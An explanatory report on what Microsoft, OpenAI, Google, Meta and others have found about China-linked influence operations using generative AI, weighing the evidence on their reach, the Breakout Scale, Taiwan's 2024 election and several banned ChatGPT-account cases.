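# What AI company threat reports show about Chinese influence operations using generative AI

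## Chinese influence operations and what AI companies can see of them

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. A Chinese embassy that praises Chinese policy under its own name is doing ordinary propaganda. If the same praise came from a hundred fake accounts posing as Americans, it would be part of an influence operation, whether or not it was true.

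Microsoft has published threat reports since 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2024. These reports describe misuse that a company has found on its own service or on the wider internet. Many cover operations linked to China whose operators used generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. They used it to write posts, make pictures and artificial newsreaders, translate, and draft paperwork. The companies nearly always conclude that few real people responded. How much weight to give that conclusion depends on what each company could observe and on how the same operations fared before they had these tools.

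### Spamouflage before generative AI

The Chinese network with the longest public record is Spamouflage, a large set of fake accounts that Google calls Dragonbridge and Microsoft calls Storm-1376. Researchers at Graphika, a social media analysis firm, coined the name Spamouflage. *Spamouflage* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) described hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that attacked the Hong Kong protesters, and judged the network "active and prolific, but ultimately low-impact". The network's other early target was Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese billionaire and critic of the Communist Party. When Graphika published *Spamouflage Dragon Goes to America* in 2020, its researchers had still not established a connection between the network and any government body.

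In early 2021, Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng reported in *Spamouflage Breakout* that a handful of the network's many thousands of accounts had reached real and sometimes prominent people, an exception to its low impact. These accounts had personalities. One posed as a young woman called He Jingrun and mixed the network's videos with retweets of Chinese diplomats. In March 2020 this account posted a video of a parade for Covid medics, China's ambassador to Panama quoted it, and about ten hours later the Panamanian news channel TVN Noticias posted the same video to its 866,000 followers. Venezuela's foreign minister and a Pakistani politician also shared the network's material, apparently without knowing where it came from. The researchers saw no such breakout on Facebook.

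Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave the fullest account of the network's size in August 2023. It removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts, and found the network operating on more than 50 platforms and forums. The targets included Taiwan, the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and Chinese speakers around the world. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) described clusters of operators in different parts of China who kept office hours. They posted in bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper. Clusters hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers and posted identical "personal" comments, sometimes with a serial number still attached, as though someone had copied them from a numbered list.

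Meta also made an attribution, a judgement about who runs an operation. Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers had long suspected the various clusters belonged together but could not prove it. Meta's investigators now treated them as one operation, and *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) reported that they could link it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". That wording leaves open which agency, if any, gave those people orders, and Meta published far more about the shift patterns and shared servers than about the police link itself. But Meta could examine the accounts from the inside, which Graphika could not, and that is a reason to give its judgement more weight than an outsider's.

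The best early figures on audience size come from Google, which owns YouTube. In 2022 Google disabled 53,177 Dragonbridge YouTube channels, of which 58% had no subscribers. Of the videos on them, 42% had no views and 83% had fewer than 100, according to Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*. Nearly 95% of the Dragonbridge blogs that Google closed in December 2022 on Blogger, its blogging service, had ten views or fewer. The few comments the network received came mostly from other Dragonbridge accounts.

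These numbers need some care as a baseline. Most of the network's uploads had no political message (they were clips of animals, landscapes, food and sport), so the percentages cover all of its videos and may not hold for the political ones. Google also counted subscribers when it shut a channel down, and channels caught early had little time to gain any. The 2022 activity was not wholly free of AI either. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) reports that Graphika found AI-generated news hosts in the network's videos that year. Still, the network had low engagement before generative AI tools became common, so later findings of low engagement should not be surprising.

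### Who sees what

Microsoft's reports on Chinese influence operations rely on public content. Its analysts look at a video, image or post and infer that AI made it. This lets them catch material from any company's tools, and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they are used. But the analysts never see the request that produced an item, or work that nobody posts, such as plans and progress reports. They are likely to do better at identifying a stiff AI-generated newsreader than a fluent paragraph, and operators can remove the known signs of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that readers had come to treat as a sign of machine writing.

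OpenAI's investigators start with ChatGPT accounts, where they can read what a user asked for and what came back, so they do not have to guess whether AI was involved. They then search the internet for matching posts. They often find them, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. Many requests are also ambiguous, since a propagandist's request to translate a paragraph or fix a website looks the same as anyone else's. OpenAI also cannot see what operators do with another company's model. It has seen operators use ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators, for example, but could not confirm which generator they used. Accounts that its investigators never notice are missing from its reports.

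Only the social media platforms hold full data on views and on the accounts behind them. In Meta's 2023 case, about 560,000 accounts followed the Spamouflage Pages, which would look like a respectable audience from outside. Meta could see where the followers were, and judged that the operators had bought the Pages from spam dealers with inauthentic followers already attached. These followers were mainly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, none of which the operation targeted. An outside researcher who counted followers could not easily have corrected the figure. However, a platform has this much detail only about its own service. It does not see the prompt behind a post, and it has no record of a campaign's planning unless the planners used that service to do it.

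At Meta, Nimmo and colleagues wrote that platforms, researchers, media, governments and domain registrars each have a "unique but limited view", and the best-documented cases tend to be joint work. Meta's own investigation began with public reporting about activity elsewhere on the internet that targeted a human-rights organisation. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation and published details that let OpenAI connect it to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before, a link neither company could have found from its own logs alone.

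### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI usually reports the reach of an operation as a number from one to six. The system comes from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, a paper published in 2020 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Nimmo wanted a way to compare operations while they were still running, using evidence that other researchers could check, without knowing what the operators hoped to achieve. The categories are based on where the operation's material has spread.

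| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media: mainstream media repeat the material |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

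The Breakout Scale rates how far an operation spreads. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) says it gauges impact "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted", so a rating doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The step from Category 1 to Category 2 is also less informative than it looks. OpenAI describes Category 2 as activity on multiple platforms with no breakout into authentic communities, and the June 2026 instalment of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put a China-linked cluster in Category 1 because the activity stayed on a single platform. On that reading, a network of fake accounts that talk only to each other moves from Category 1 to Category 2 by opening accounts on a second platform, even if it gains no real readers.

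At the upper end of the scale, the rating depends heavily on whether one rates a few accounts or the whole network. A few Spamouflage accounts could arguably have been rated 5 in 2020, since a foreign minister was among those who shared the network's posts, but the network as a whole had nothing like that reach.

Ben Nimmo, who created the scale, now helps to apply it at OpenAI. He was one of the Graphika researchers who named Spamouflage in 2019. By 2023 he led threat intelligence at Meta, where he called the network "the largest, though unsuccessful" operation of its kind, as DW reported. He co-wrote OpenAI's October 2025 report, and Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) gives his title as principal investigator. His involvement helps keep the ratings consistent, since he knows what the categories were for. It also means that the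 findings of low impact from Graphika, Meta and OpenAI are less independent of one another than they appear. Google's view counts are valuable partly because they came from a different team with its own data.

A rating is a judgement based on the evidence available at the time, and OpenAI has publicly revised at least one. In October 2024 it placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have set up "information partnerships" with websites based in Britain. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had instead exploited technical flaws to put their content on the sites without the administrators' knowledge. A year later OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

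The audience figures for Stop News show how much judgement goes into assigning a category. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Yet a YouTube channel with the operation's videos had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and one clip on its YouTube or TikTok channels reached 63,300 views. OpenAI kept the operation in Category 2 because it found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. This fits the scale, which is based on movement between communities. But the YouTube views would still matter if the viewers were people, which YouTube can check and OpenAI cannot.

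OpenAI does not give every operation a low rating. In October 2026, it gave a 5 to a Russian operation that ran a front think tank in Latin America, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

A more basic objection is that some operations are not meant to reach a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral but fits poorly when operators are trying to build relationships or settle into a community. Anthropic had made a similar point in April 2025 about a commercial service that ran fake personas for clients. The objection has some force for China, because harassment of a dissident can work even if only the dissident reads it. Such a campaign would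 rank at the bottom of the scale however much harm it did.

### Adoption and engagement

All of these reports deal with both adoption and engagement. Adoption is the operators' use of AI for any part of their work, whether or not anyone sees the result. Engagement is the views, likes, shares, comments and follows they receive, which count as authentic only when they come from people outside the operation. OpenAI distinguished the two from the start. Its May 2024 report covered five operations, including Spamouflage, that had used its models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for accounts, translate, and debug code. None of the five scored above Category 2. Some had even used the models to write replies to their own posts, which shows adoption but isn't authentic engagement.

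OpenAI's headline claim was that the operations did not appear to have gained meaningfully more engagement or reach *as a result of its services*. This claim is only about what AI added, and a test of it would ideally compare figures from before and after the operations began using AI.

Operators may well adopt generative AI faster than it increases their influence. Before 2023, Spamouflage's operators attached English headlines to Chinese articles and wrote "Freud" for "Floyd". A language model can fix such mistakes in seconds, but it can't give a real audience to a Page whose followers are fake accounts in another country. Meta's investigators also suspected that the operators might just have been trying to meet a production quota, which would give them a reason to use a tool that writes faster even if nobody reads the output.

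Google's figures allow a rough comparison of Dragonbridge's reach in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, as Dragonbridge kept experimenting with AI, Google disabled more than 57,000 of its channels, and 80% had no subscribers, a higher share than the year before. But the share of videos with no views fell from 42% to 30%, and the share with fewer than 100 views fell from 83% to a little over 65%. A change in how quickly videos were removed, a different mix of videos, or bought views could each produce a shift of that size. Butler concluded that AI-generated videos and images had not brought significantly higher engagement from real viewers.

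He recorded one exception, on X, which Google could observe only from outside. Analysts at Mandiant, Google's security firm, found a small group of Dragonbridge accounts that posed as Americans, joined "follow trains" in which users agree to follow one another, copied posts from real people and used AI-generated images. These accounts drew more engagement from seemingly authentic users than the rest of the network did. Because they used all of these tactics at once, the effect of the images can't be separated from that of the others.

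## Microsoft's 2024 reports and Taiwan's election

In *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (September 2023), Microsoft reported that suspected Chinese influence accounts had been posting AI-made images on Western social media since about March of that year. The images appeared to come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. According to Microsoft, they were more eye-catching than the awkward graphics of earlier campaigns, and real users engaged with and reposted them more often, even when they had obvious flaws, such as a Statue of Liberty with too many fingers on the hand holding the torch.

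Microsoft gave no figures for this, so "higher" engagement could mean anything from a few extra reposts to a real audience. It also did not explain how it told authentic users from fake ones, but elsewhere in the report it treated lopsided engagement counts as a sign of coordination. Its example was a post of a Taiwanese-language video urging Taiwan's government to surrender to Beijing, which had 10,000 shares and one comment. The AI images may not account for all the extra engagement. Microsoft described a newer set of accounts run by real people who posed as American voters and replied to other users. If those accounts posted the images, their more convincing behaviour could explain the increase. A cruder campaign of more than 1,800 accounts against Safeguard Defenders, a Spanish organisation that had exposed overseas Chinese police stations, rarely drew meaningful engagement.

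### The evidence from Taiwan

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which resists Beijing's claim to the island, nominated Lai Ching-te (also called William Lai) to succeed President Tsai Ing-wen. In April, Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) gave a timeline of AI content from the campaign. Microsoft wrote that this was the first time it had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

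That "first" covers only what Microsoft itself had observed states doing. For example, fake audio of a politician and a journalist had already circulated before an election in Slovakia, but *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) describes the case without naming a state behind it. The timeline also includes several items that Storm-1376, Microsoft's name for Spamouflage at the time, only amplified. The group created content in at least two of the other campaigns.

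The best-known item is a set of audio clips, posted on election day, in which Terry Gou seemed to endorse another candidate. Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, had left the race in November and formally endorsed nobody. Microsoft called the voice "likely" AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. That shows the clips were fake, but a good mimic could also have made them, and Microsoft mentions no forensic test. Microsoft attributed the clips to Storm-1376 but published no evidence for the link.

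A forged letter with the same endorsement had circulated days earlier and Taiwanese fact-checkers had debunked it, so voters had some warning. Microsoft gave no view count for the clips, reporting only that YouTube acted before they reached a significant number of users. That is good evidence that YouTube acted quickly, but it is little help in judging whether voters would have believed the voice.

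In December, Storm-1376 had promoted a series of memes that counted down the days until the DPP lost power. Some accused Lai of embezzling money from an infrastructure programme. Microsoft labelled the memes AI-generated without explaining how it knew. They were written in the simplified characters that mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. This supports the attribution to a mainland author but doesn't prove it, since anyone can type simplified characters. It is also a reason to doubt that the memes persuaded many Taiwanese readers. Microsoft gave no engagement figures for them.

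The makers of the artificial newsreaders used CapCut, a video editor from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Microsoft noticed the same presenter in Storm-1376's videos about Myanmar and in a campaign aimed at Taiwan. This is weak evidence that the same operator made both, because other CapCut customers may be able to use the same ready-made presenter. Microsoft also cited the *Taipei Times*, whose source was an unnamed national security official, according to Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024).

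The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published a fuller case for Chinese origin five days after the vote. ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) traced many of the videos to a 318-page document called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", which falsely accused Tsai of corruption and promiscuity. The document's remaining metadata included the name of a word processor common only in mainland China. Some accounts in the wider campaign against Lai had also taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns, which is probably the strongest evidence of Chinese origin. ASPI also found that they tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time, but Taiwan shares that time zone, so the hours can't distinguish a Chinese operator from a Taiwanese one.

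ASPI counted at least 490 YouTube videos about the document between 4 and 10 January, before YouTube suspended the channels. Nick Monaco, a Microsoft analyst, mentioned "thousands of videos" in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Gingham Typhoon’s Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024). Both numbers count uploads. Monaco's only comments on audience were that YouTube acted very quickly and that the network's posts often reached nobody except its own accounts.

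Monaco also explained that Microsoft renames an influence actor from "Storm" to "Flood" once it has enough evidence to tie the actor to a government. In April 2024, Microsoft still called the network Storm-1376, though it already described the network as linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By October, Microsoft called it Taizi Flood and linked it to China's Ministry of Public Security.

### Hawaii, Fukushima and fake American voters

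The Microsoft report covers several campaigns outside Taiwan. During the Maui wildfires of August 2023, Storm-1376 claimed in at least 31 languages that the US government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon", and added AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses. Monaco said Microsoft had used in-house tools and other techniques to identify the pictures. For the network's campaign against Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, Microsoft wrote only that the content bore "the hallmarks of AI generation".

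A third group of accounts posed as American voters on X, sometimes with AI-enhanced visuals, and asked followers what they thought of immigration or a presidential candidate. Microsoft judged with "moderate confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party ran them. The accounts dated from as early as 2012 or 2013 but began posting under their current identities only in early 2023, so the operators may have bought them. Monaco described them as a separate network from Spamouflage, with much more effort put into each persona.

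### "Fails to sway"

Microsoft put its Taiwan findings under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Its announcement, *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, more cautiously reported "little evidence" that the efforts had swayed opinion. The cautious wording is closer to what Microsoft could know, because its analysts had not surveyed voters, and the large numbers in the report, such as Storm-1376's 175 websites and 58 languages, measure the network's output.

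At the end of the report, Microsoft warned that China's experiments with AI "may prove effective down the line". Their impact was low and could grow later, but the report has no audience figures to show whether it was already growing. Microsoft wrote that campaigns had "varying levels of resonance" and that no single formula worked consistently. It did not revisit its claim from the previous September that AI images had raised engagement.

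Later that month, Microsoft compared AI content from Russia, Iran and China ahead of the US election. It found that state-made AI content had rarely spread widely and had truly deceived an audience in only a few cases. Fake news stories with a stolen media logo, a routine Russian method, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video its analysts had assessed. Audio had more effect than video, especially in private messages, where there is no crowd to point out the flaws. On that reasoning, the Gou recording was more dangerous in format than the newsreaders, and its quick removal may have mattered more. The report also includes screenshots of two posts by accounts posing as American voters, with 3,221 and 2,949 views. These are among the few audience figures Microsoft published for Chinese accounts, but they don't show how many viewers were real.

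The most successful Chinese operation in Microsoft's election reports may not have relied on AI. In September, Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) described how a group called Storm-1852 had increased its reach with short videos criticising Joe Biden's administration and Kamala Harris's campaign. Its operators replied to comments and ran polls, and they released videos edited from news footage within four to five hours of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Microsoft did not mention AI in its account of the group.

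Microsoft also did not mention AI when it described Spamouflage's attacks on Republican members of Congress in *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024). A campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn got "virtually no authentic engagement", while posts about Representative Barry Moore, many of them antisemitic, drew some engagement from real users. The report concludes more broadly that cruder techniques had far more reach than AI content, but this conclusion is based on Russian examples.

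### What researchers in Taiwan found

Taiwanese fact-checkers examined some of the same material. In *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, an article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Li (2024) described a recording in which a speaker who sounded like Lai called himself "immoral Lai". The centre sent it to forensic experts, who found that the voice was synthetic. This is stronger evidence than Microsoft gave for the Gou clips. Another video used a fake voice to make the US congressman Rob Wittman appear to endorse Lai. The footage came from a 2022 interview about Ukraine, and Li thought most Taiwanese viewers would struggle to spot the flaws because they didn't know Wittman. Li did not say who had made the video.

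Li's article also reports that the AI videos spread beyond the network. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, some with operators in Cambodia and Myanmar, had boosted the videos and shared them in local Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs. This doesn't show that people in those groups watched them, and visible reactions were a poor guide to whether they did. The FactCheck Center found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on a video claiming that Lai had mistresses, and 98 of them had published their first posts in the same four months of 2022.

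Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, raised a different problem with how Microsoft judged success. They interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around the time of the election, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The interviewees had expected deepfakes but saw relatively few. They worried less about single fakes that deceive people than about distortion, which makes a view look more common than it is or crowds out other topics. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared distortion to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through.

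AI helps operators fake a consensus because it can reword one message hundreds of times. Earlier networks pasted identical text, which gave them away. Daepp and colleagues call the reworded messages "AIPasta" and cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake them for a real consensus than they were with identical copies. They count Taiwan's AI newsreaders as an example. A few views on each of several hundred videos might be enough for an operator with this aim.

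But the videos can't distort what Taiwanese voters see if YouTube removes them within days and mainly fake accounts have watched them. The operators' share of the whole conversation would be a better measure than views per video. The *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) found that troll accounts produced 41,733 of about 2.2 million pieces of online discussion, or 1.87%, in the week to 6 January. The share could have been much higher on some topics, and the figure covers all trolls, whether or not they were Chinese or used AI.

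Daepp and colleagues also found a weakness in one of Microsoft's clues. Taiwanese investigators have long looked for mistakes in the conversion from simplified to traditional characters, but AI helps operators avoid them. An analyst who relies on such mistakes will catch the careless operators, who are probably also the least convincing, so Chinese AI content could look less effective than it is.

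The study is only a partly independent check on Microsoft. Two of its authors, including the lead author, work at Microsoft Research, and Monaco is thanked in the acknowledgements. The team interviewed experts, not ordinary voters, and in Taiwan it spoke to nobody who made such content. Its evidence for distortion is therefore mostly the judgement of people who work to counter it.

Some other material clearly did spread. Some YouTube and TikTok videos that claimed to show election tampering drew millions of views, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*. *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau, 2025) describes a panic over a plan to admit Indian migrant workers. Accounts with suspected links to China exploited the panic, which led to a small street protest in December 2023. Neither source attributes the spread to AI. There was already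 real anger about the migrant worker plan, so it is hard to tell how much the accounts added.

The clearest counterexample to low engagement is a separate network of YouTube channels of Chinese origin, which ASPI found in late 2023 and which did not focus on the election. The channels used AI-generated voiceovers to argue, among other things, that China was winning its technology contest with the United States. They had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of those may have been fake, but the totals are far above anything Microsoft reported for AI content in Taiwan.

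### Lai's victory

ASPI thought Lai's win suggested that China had been ineffective in swinging the presidential vote, and judged the overall impact likely to be minimal. But Lai faced a divided opposition, after a plan for a joint ticket collapsed in November, so he could have lost votes to the propaganda and still won. The DPP also lost its majority in the legislature. One of its defeated candidates, Lin Ching-yi, had been a target of mass replies and sexual slurs from Spamouflage accounts.

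Neither her defeat nor Lai's victory shows whether the operations affected the vote. ASPI thought discontent with the DPP's domestic policies and the cost of living was a more likely reason for the party's lost majority. The operators may also have had goals that vote counts don't measure. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that foreign narratives in the election were meant to undermine trust in democracy more than to promote particular candidates.

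Analysts at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that monitored the campaign, found it hard to separate manipulation from genuine opinion and left open whether the campaign had influenced voters, Taiwan News reported. To find out, researchers would need to know which voters saw the content and compare them with similar voters who did not. Microsoft's reports contained no such data. ASPI complained that researchers could not even get archives of accounts that platforms had removed.

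## Posts traced to banned ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's investigators work from ChatGPT accounts, so unlike Microsoft's analysts, they don't have to infer that AI made a post. They search the internet for what the accounts generated, and when they find a match, they look at who posted it and count the views, likes and replies. In April 2024, for example, an X account criticised Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School, and ten comments appeared under the post. OpenAI could tell from the prompts that Spamouflage's operators had used ChatGPT to generate the post and all ten comments, which otherwise would have looked like a small conversation.

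A match links a text to a ChatGPT account but doesn't identify the person using the account. OpenAI usually infers that an operator is in China from the language of the prompts, the hours of activity and the use of a VPN, which hides a user's location. One user in the case OpenAI calls Sneer Review told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. A "China-linked" case may therefore involve officials or contractors, and OpenAI often can't tell which.

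The search can also miss text that an operator rewrites before posting, and it doesn't find private messages. Many of the accounts that posted Spamouflage's ChatGPT text posted even more material that seemed to be written by people with imperfect English. The matched posts are therefore only a sample of what a network publishes, and may not be typical.

### Eight cases

The table lists eight Chinese cases that OpenAI published between May 2024 and June 2026. It leaves out the campaign against Japan's prime minister because the posts OpenAI found from that campaign did not appear to come from ChatGPT. OpenAI's influence reports of August and October 2026 were about Russian and Iranian operations.

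| Case | Published | Main uses of ChatGPT | Response OpenAI found | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage | May 2024 | Comments, articles, summaries of social media posts, fixing code | Little from real people; some posts had no viewers except OpenAI's investigators | 2 |
| Sponsored Discontent | February 2025 | English comments about Cai Xia; Spanish news articles | Minimal for the comments; not measured for the articles | 4 |
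| Sneer Review | June 2025 | Comments in English, Chinese and Urdu; a performance review | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos and about 10,000 views for a typical post by the main X account, all of doubtful authenticity | Low 3, if the figures are genuine |
| VAGue Focus | June 2025 | Posts by fake journalists; translated messages to possible sources | No significant authentic engagement | Low 2, public activity only |
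| Uncle Spam | June 2025 | Posts for and against US tariffs; logos for fake American veterans | Few or no likes on most posts | 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line | October 2025 | Posts about the South China Sea, the Philippines and Hong Kong; advice on gaining followers | Minimal or none for most posts | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | Comments and images about electricity prices; work reports | Little authentic engagement | No separate rating |
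| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | Comments and cartoons about US trade and technology policy; work reports | Little or none for most posts | 1 |

For most of these cases, OpenAI described the audience's response but gave few numbers. It could have given more, as it did in its June 2025 report for an Iranian network whose typical posts had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. The same figures for Uncle Spam would show whether "little authentic engagement" meant ten views per post or a thousand.

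The results also depend on when OpenAI looked. Sneer Review was apparently just getting started when OpenAI banned its accounts. X had already suspended many of the accounts in Nine—emdash Line, which may partly explain that operation's failure. A ChatGPT ban does not necessarily stop a network. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of Nine—emdash Line on X, and OpenAI acknowledged that those accounts had stayed active after it banned the operators from ChatGPT.

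The Breakout rating for VAGue Focus covers only its public posts, which came from a network of nine X accounts and one website. Its operators also posed as journalists and consultants, and they translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy and offers to buy classified documents. A reply from a well-placed official could matter more than thousands of likes, but it would not affect the rating. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had accepted an offer.

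Other companies offer limited support for OpenAI's findings. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on Uncle Spam and had reported on the same group in 2022, so the identification does not rest on ChatGPT data alone. However, the posts OpenAI described were on X and Bluesky, where Meta can't measure the audience. Google's earlier conclusion that AI had not brought Dragonbridge significantly more real engagement is better evidence, because Google owns YouTube and can measure engagement there, but it covers 2023. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations and state propaganda institutions among its cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they can show what operators are able to do with AI but not how the average operation performs.

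In three of the eight cases, the operators also used ChatGPT for their own paperwork. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon asked it to polish work reports, including one on how to build an audience on Facebook. That report recommended believable everyday personas, backup accounts, and a mix of ordinary posts and paid advertising. The operators evidently knew that building an audience was harder than writing posts. But all the examples OpenAI published from this campaign are from X, and OpenAI did not describe any Facebook ads that the operators had bought.

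### Sneer Review

Sneer Review has the highest engagement figures in the table, but there are good reasons to doubt them. OpenAI took the name from the operators' campaign against *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese video and board game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming the game had faced a widespread backlash.

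The operators did something similar on TikTok. One video falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators generated 220 comments for the video, and TikTok displayed 199. OpenAI concluded that the operators had probably produced most of the visible comments. The totals alone don't prove this, because the operators may not have posted all 220 and real people may have written some of the 199. But OpenAI had also found many of the network's generated comments on TikTok and X, so its explanation is the more likely one.

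It is harder to tell whether the combined 25,000 likes on the operation's two TikTok videos were fake. The fake comments are a reason for suspicion, but a shocking video can also attract real viewers. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI notes that some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes, so 25,000 could have cost under $250. On Facebook, one of the operation's videos had more than 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, which OpenAI considered a sign of inauthentic engagement. Neither of the operation's two Facebook Pages had any followers.

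OpenAI's rating therefore depends on whether the likes and views on X and TikTok are authentic. If they are, the operation belongs at the low end of Category 3. If most are fake, it belongs lower. Only X and TikTok have the data to determine which is true.

The operators' performance review may help explain why they faked a response. It described how they had set up and run the operation, including timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, such as logging in to each account to check that it worked. The activity OpenAI saw online closely matched these procedures. OpenAI's summary does not mention any measure of whether real people responded. If managers judged the operators on tasks completed and visible activity, 199 comments would have been useful to the operators even if the comments were fake.

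### Sponsored Discontent

The only operation in the table with an unconditional Category 4 rating placed its articles in established news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) lists 19 Spanish-language articles that matched text from the banned accounts. Fourteen appeared in four Peruvian outlets, including six in *La República*, and the rest appeared in Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. The articles criticised the United States over issues such as homelessness, fentanyl, tariffs and aid to Ukraine, and attacked both main American parties.

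The operators asked ChatGPT to translate and expand publicly available Chinese articles. News sites often published the results the same day. Almost all the outlets credited the same individual, and some identified this person as the legal representative of what OpenAI believes is a Chinese company.

At least some of the articles were probably paid for. One was labelled as sponsored, and the operators had used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI didn't claim that all 19 were advertisements. But if most were, the editors had sold the space, whereas Category 4 suggests that they picked up the story themselves.

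OpenAI based the rating on the news sites' wide readership and said it could not independently measure engagement with the articles. A site's readership is a poor guide to how many people read one article, especially a sponsored one that may never appear on the front page. The 19 articles could have had anywhere from a few hundred readers to several hundred thousand, and the publishers could check the number in their traffic records.

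The same accounts also generated comments attacking Cai Xia, which drew minimal engagement on X. The articles had a far better chance of finding readers because the operators had access to newspapers. AI made the articles cheaper to produce and perhaps more fluent, but a human translator could have done the same work. Access to the newspapers probably depended more on money and contacts than on AI.

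### What AI contributed

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. A user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference better than the use of AI did.

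This evidence is useful, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The six texts differed, and OpenAI gave follower counts only for the accounts whose posts got the most and fewest views. The top post had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, but its account had only about 725 times as many followers, so something else may have helped it, such as its wording or X's recommendations. The case shows that AI-written posts can be popular, but that using AI doesn't guarantee an audience. Its main limitation is that there was no human-written post for comparison, so it can't show whether the same accounts would have had more or fewer views if a person had written the posts.

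Nimmo made a similar point in 2024, telling Michigan Public that operators who can't put their content in front of people in a credible way are "going to struggle getting it across".

Reach and persuasiveness are separate. A post with 150,000 views might not change any minds, and low engagement on X is no evidence that the texts were unconvincing. In experiments such as the one on "AIPasta", reach is usually not a problem because the researchers show the text to participants. The "AIPasta" result is a reason to take AI propaganda seriously when it does find readers. It doesn't conflict with OpenAI's findings, because the operators OpenAI banned had to find their own readers and mostly failed.

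The highest-rated Russian operations had other ways to find readers. In February 2026, OpenAI placed an operation called No Bell at the low end of Category 4 because African news sites had published its articles. Many of them carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. The operation had little success on social media, where one of its Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

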